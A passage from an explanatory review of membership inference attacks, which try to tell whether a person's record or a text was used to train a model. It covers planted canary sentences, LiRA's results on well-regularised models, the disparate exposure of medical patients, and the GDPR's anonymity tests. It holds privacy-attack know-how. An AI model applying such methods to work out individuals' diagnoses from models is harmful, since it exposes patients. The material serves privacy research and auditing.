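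Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, are more optimistic, provided that the attacker tests many documents together. The reasoning is the same as for DNA pools, where many tiny shifts add up to strong evidence. If single texts have an AUC of *A*, and their scores are independent and follow Gaussian curves of equal width, the average score of *n* texts has an AUC of

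Φ(√*n* × Φ⁻¹(*A*)).

With the loss AUC of 0.513 from the Pile, averaging the loss over a collection of 100 texts would raise the AUC to 0.63, and averaging over 1,000 would raise it to 0.85. Averaging also strengthens any other difference between the groups. If a gap in dates alone gave an AUC of 0.513, a collection of 1,000 texts would still reach 0.85, even if the developer had used none of them. Wu and Cao raise this concern about dataset inference, which compares a suspected collection with one that the developer certainly did not use.

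Random planted texts avoid the problem. Meeus and colleagues recommend them as one of four ways to test attacks fairly, along with random splits of the training data, fine-tuning on random subsets, and statistical corrections for texts collected afterwards. A publisher could use them as follows:

1. Generate 1,000 random sentences by the same procedure.
2. Choose one by lot, add it to a web page and keep the others secret.
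3. After the model's release, compute its loss on all 1,000 sentences and rank them.

If the developer did not use the page, the planted sentence is equally likely to have any rank, so its chance of having the lowest loss is exactly 1 in 1,000. The publisher needs no reference models and no assumptions about how losses vary. Baidoo and Diboo describe a measure called exposure, which expresses such a rank as log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank), or about 10 for the lowest of 1,000.

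The publisher has to plant the sentence before the developer collects the data, and later needs access to the model's token probabilities. A single copy may leave too weak a trace to detect, while many identical copies are easier for the developer to find and delete. A positive result is evidence that the developer trained the model on text containing the planted sentence, but it doesn't show that the publisher's other pages were in the training set.

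## How large is the risk to people whose records are used?

What a positive result reveals about a person depends partly on who else the attacker tests. On CIFAR-10, LiRA found 8.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Suppose an attack on a hospital's model does equally well, and the attacker tests 100,000 people:

| Members among those tested | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a member |
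|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,200 | 50 | 98.8% |
| 1% | 84 | 99 | 46% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 100 | 8% |

The model and the attack are the same in every row. A positive result multiplies the odds of membership by TPR/FPR, which is 84 here, so odds of 1 to 99 (a 1% probability) become 84 to 99 (about 46%). The attacker would need a ratio of about 1,900 to be 95% sure when only 1% of candidates are members. Differential privacy with an ε of 1 and a negligible δ limits the ratio to *e*, so a positive result could raise a probability of 1% to at most 2.7%.

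If an attacker tests everyone in a city, very few of them will be members of the training set. But if the attacker knows that someone was a patient at a hospital that trained its model on half of its patients, the chance that the person is a member is 50% before the attack begins. Even an unreliable result can do harm. If the hospital trained the model only on cancer patients, an insurer might act on a 46% chance that an applicant was one of them. That would harm both members and the non-members whom the attack wrongly flags.

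### LiRA against carefully trained models

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues argue that earlier tests made LiRA look more dangerous than it is. They tested the attack on two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on traffic signs and shopping records. For each way of training a model, they trained 256 models and attacked each in turn, using the other 255 as shadow models.

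The first models were trained similarly to those in the original LiRA experiments. The next set was trained with methods that reduce overfitting: greater alteration of the training images, stronger weight decay, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The last set combined these methods with transfer learning, in which training starts from a network already trained on another dataset, here ImageNet.

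They also changed how the attacker chooses a threshold. Instead of using the target model's own members and non-members, the attacker finds the threshold that gives the desired FPR on each shadow model and uses the median. These are the results for CIFAR-10 with a desired FPR of 0.1%:

| Training | Test accuracy | Members found | Precision if 50% are members | Precision if 10% are members | Precision if 1% are members |
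|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the original | 93.6% | 9.2% | 98.9% | 91.0% | 48.4% |
| Less overfitting | 94.1% | 3.5% | 97.0% | 79.2% | 26.6% |
| Less overfitting and transfer learning | 97.0% | 0.8% | 89.2% | 48.2% | 7.9% |

The table shows the version of LiRA that uses a single standard deviation for all records, because it found more training-set members for the carefully trained models than the standard version did. The paper emphasises the standard version, whose TPR fell about 20-fold between the first and last kinds of training. For an attacker who used the better version each time, the TPR would fall 12-fold, which is still a large reduction, and the model also became more accurate. However, the test measures only the exposure of the CIFAR-10 images, not of the ImageNet photographs that the network had learned from earlier.

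Reducing overfitting on CIFAR-10 lowered the accuracy gap only from 6.3 to 4.7 points, but it lowered the ratio of test loss to training loss from 71 to 1.9. Across 41 set-ups, LiRA generally found more members when this ratio was higher, so the researchers recommend it as a warning sign that takes little computation. A low ratio is less informative. Standard LiRA found 4.5% of members for a shopping model with a ratio of 1.7, but only 2.7% for the CIFAR-10 model with a ratio of 1.9.

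A stricter threshold makes positive results more reliable but finds fewer members. At a target false-positive rate of 0.001%, the attack found less than 0.1% of the transfer-learning model's members. If 1% of candidates were members, its precision would average 59% across models. That figure is probably too high, because the average counts every model with no false positives as 100% precise. Calculating precision from the average true-positive and false-positive rates gives roughly 30%.

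The researchers then repeated the whole CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, changing only the random choices made in training. At the stricter threshold, LiRA flagged 4,833 images in at least one run but only 367 of them (7.6%) in all 12. Part of this gap comes from the number of runs, since adding a run can never lower the first count or raise the second. For any two runs, about half of the images flagged in either were flagged in both.

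Ranking the images by LiRA's scores gave steadier results. The ranks in different runs had an average correlation of 0.83, and two runs shared an average of 330 of their top 500 images. An image in the top 1% in one run but not in another was usually still in the other run's top 6%. An auditor can therefore use LiRA to choose which records to examine, if the list also includes records just below the cut-off. The researchers caution that disagreement between runs does not make any particular released model safe.

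### Conditions for a serious threat

Three of the same researchers reviewed 13 attacks in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*. They consider an attack a genuine threat only if it meets five conditions:

1. The attacker can use membership to learn something sensitive about a particular person with certainty, starting from information that an attacker might plausibly have.
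2. The attack works on a model with an accuracy gap of at most 10 points.
3. The model's test accuracy is within 5% of the best available, so that someone might actually use it.
4. At least 95% of positive results are correct when 10% of candidates are members.
5. The attack is affordable. The review classes any attack that needs two or more extra models as high-cost.

The researchers checked 61 combinations of an attack and a dataset. The accuracy gap was small enough in 10 of the 37 cases where they could calculate it, and the model was competitive in 12 of the 50 cases where the test accuracy was known. Only 16 of the 61 met the condition on precision. No attack met all of the last four conditions.

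This is good evidence that published success rates overstate the danger to a typical, well-trained model. It is weaker evidence that the attacks would fail on such a model, because an experiment on an overfitted model doesn't show how they would perform on a well-trained one. The limit on extra models also seems too strict, since an attacker may be able to download suitable ones.

The researchers give a different argument for the first condition. If the training set covers only part of the population, a person can deny being in it, because someone else might match everything the attacker knows. If it covers everyone, membership is already known. This argument is convincing when the attacker knows only a person's age, sex and postcode, but less convincing when the attacker has the person's chest X-ray, which anyone else is unlikely to match. Membership in a dataset limited to cancer patients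 also reveals a person's diagnosis, even if the dataset doesn't include every cancer patient.

### The most exposed patients

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured the exposure of individual patients in seven datasets. Two contain chest X-rays, and the others contain mammograms, skin photographs, retinal images, electrocardiograms and emergency-department records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, taking the usual precautions against overfitting. They then calculated each patient's exposure in three steps:

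1. For each record, collect the logits from the roughly 100 models trained with it and the 100 trained without it.
2. Fit a Gaussian curve to each group and calculate the record's AUC from the two curves, with the same formula as for the loss AUC.
3. Take the highest AUC among the patient's records as the patient's score.

The AUC for a single record is the chance that a model trained on the record is more confident on it than a model trained without it. This measure compares many models, unlike the loss AUC, which uses one model and compares its losses across records.

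The third step slightly exaggerates exposure, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. In the mammography dataset, which has about 18 images per woman, a woman whose images do not leak at all might score about 0.57 by chance with 200 models. That is far too low to explain the scores of the most exposed patients, for whom attacks nearly always succeeded. Every dataset contained a small group of highly exposed patients, even though LiRA's ROC curve for all records together was close to that of random guessing.

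The number of exposed patients rose with the size of the model. In the skin dataset, nobody had an AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest network, while about 1 in 10,000 did with a larger one. The share was 1 in 1,000 with a vision transformer, a still larger network, and 1 in 10 when the transformer used higher-resolution images. Knolle and colleagues counted each photograph as a separate person because this dataset does not identify patients. Chest X-rays showed a similar trend but less exposure. To save computation, they trained the large networks with settings chosen for the small one. Adjusting the settings for the large networks might expose fewer people.

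Small groups were often over-represented among the most exposed 1% of records. In the emergency-department data, the share of records from Black patients was 31% higher among the most exposed 1% than in the whole dataset. For patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, it was 126% higher. The mammography models predicted breast density and received no information about tumours, yet images with findings suspicious of cancer were nearly 13 times as common among the most exposed 1% as in the whole dataset, so about 13% of such images were in the most exposed 1%. These figures compare records within a dataset, so they do not show how exposed any patient was in absolute terms. Group size explains part of the pattern, but its correlation with exposure was only weak to moderate.

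An attacker may not have the complete record. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) argues that detecting membership is not necessarily a privacy risk, but becomes much more worrying if the attacker needs little information about the person. Knolle and colleagues tested attacks that used only 20 of the 64 features in emergency-department records, including age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. Attacks became less successful overall, but some patients still had high AUCs. The same was true when the attacker had only one of an electrocardiogram's 12 signals.

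They also attacked two published chest X-ray models using RMIA. A third published model served as the only reference, so the attacker did not have to train anything. The AUCs were 0.61 and 0.65. But the members came from one hospital and the non-members from another, so the attack may partly have been telling the hospitals apart. The test shows that the attack takes little compute, but it is weak evidence that the attack can identify individual members.

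### Do these findings conflict?

The studies seem to conflict mostly because they measure the risk to different people. The sceptical studies measure how often an attacker would be right about the candidates an attack flags. Knolle and colleagues measure how well an attacker could do against one particular patient if the attacker had that patient's record and knew well how models behave with and without it.

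Even for a highly exposed patient, the attacker's confidence after a positive result depends on how likely membership seemed beforehand. If the two Gaussian curves have equal width, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to a TPR of 22% at an FPR of 0.1%. For one patient, this means the attack gives a positive result 22% of the time if the model was trained with the record and 0.1% of the time if it was trained without it. A positive result then raises an initial 1% chance of membership to 69%, and an initial 50% chance to more than 99%. For a patient with an AUC of 0.99, the TPR at the same FPR is 58%, and a positive result raises a 1% chance to 85%.

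The evidence on transfer learning is conflicting. Transfer learning greatly reduced LiRA's success on CIFAR-10, but the model that exposed 1 in 10 people in the skin dataset had first been trained on more than 14 million other images. The experiments used different data, networks and training settings, so they do not show when transfer learning protects people.

The two groups also recommend different defences. The sceptical review warns that even a 1% loss of accuracy from differential privacy could have serious consequences for the diagnosis of rare diseases. It recommends reducing overfitting and, where membership could reveal something sensitive, changing or sampling the training data. For vulnerable models, Knolle and colleagues recommend differential privacy or strict limits on access. They say the privacy guarantee should cover all of a patient's records together. With a per-record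 guarantee of ε = 1, some patients' AUCs exceeded the limit it implied for a single record.

The case for stronger protection depends mainly on what membership in the training set reveals about a person. A developer who trained a model only on patients with a stigmatised disease should plan for an attacker who already has a patient's record, because one successful inference could do serious harm. The same level of protection is harder to justify when the training set is a broad sample of the population and membership reveals almost nothing.

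### When does a model contain personal data?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous information, so whether a trained model counts as anonymous matters to anyone who develops or uses it. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the national regulators, explained that information about people in the training data can remain in a model's parameters, even if the developer did not design the model to reveal it. The model is not anonymous if someone could obtain such information by means reasonably likely to be used.

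Membership tests are one way to assess this. *How anonymous is your AI model* (2024), a summary of the opinion by the law firm Fox Rothschild, lists membership inference among the attacks developers should test for. It also lists efforts to reduce overfitting and differential privacy as relevant evidence. According to the sceptical review, the US standards agency NIST and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office also regard membership inference as a possible breach of training data confidentiality.

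The opinion's test concerns information about individuals, and the loss AUC is an average, so a low value does not by itself show that a model is anonymous. The sceptics' objections help determine which means of attack are "reasonably likely". An attack that needs hundreds of shadow models and a patient's complete record is less likely than one that needs a single downloaded model and a few facts.

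In July 2026, the EDPB adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) for public consultation. Under the draft, the same data may be anonymous for one organisation but not for another. According to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), this depends on who holds the data and what they can realistically do with it. If regulators apply this reasoning to models, a model might contain personal data for a hospital that holds its patients' scans, but not for a company that has no information about them.

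*Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) considers a model trained on tissue images after the developer has removed the patients' names and record numbers. It concludes that under the GDPR, the provider must reduce the risk of membership inference, and that a company offering access to the model shares responsibility if its system makes such inference possible. According to the same paper, the EU's AI Act requires developers to limit the memorisation of sensitive data but does not explicitly mention membership inference.
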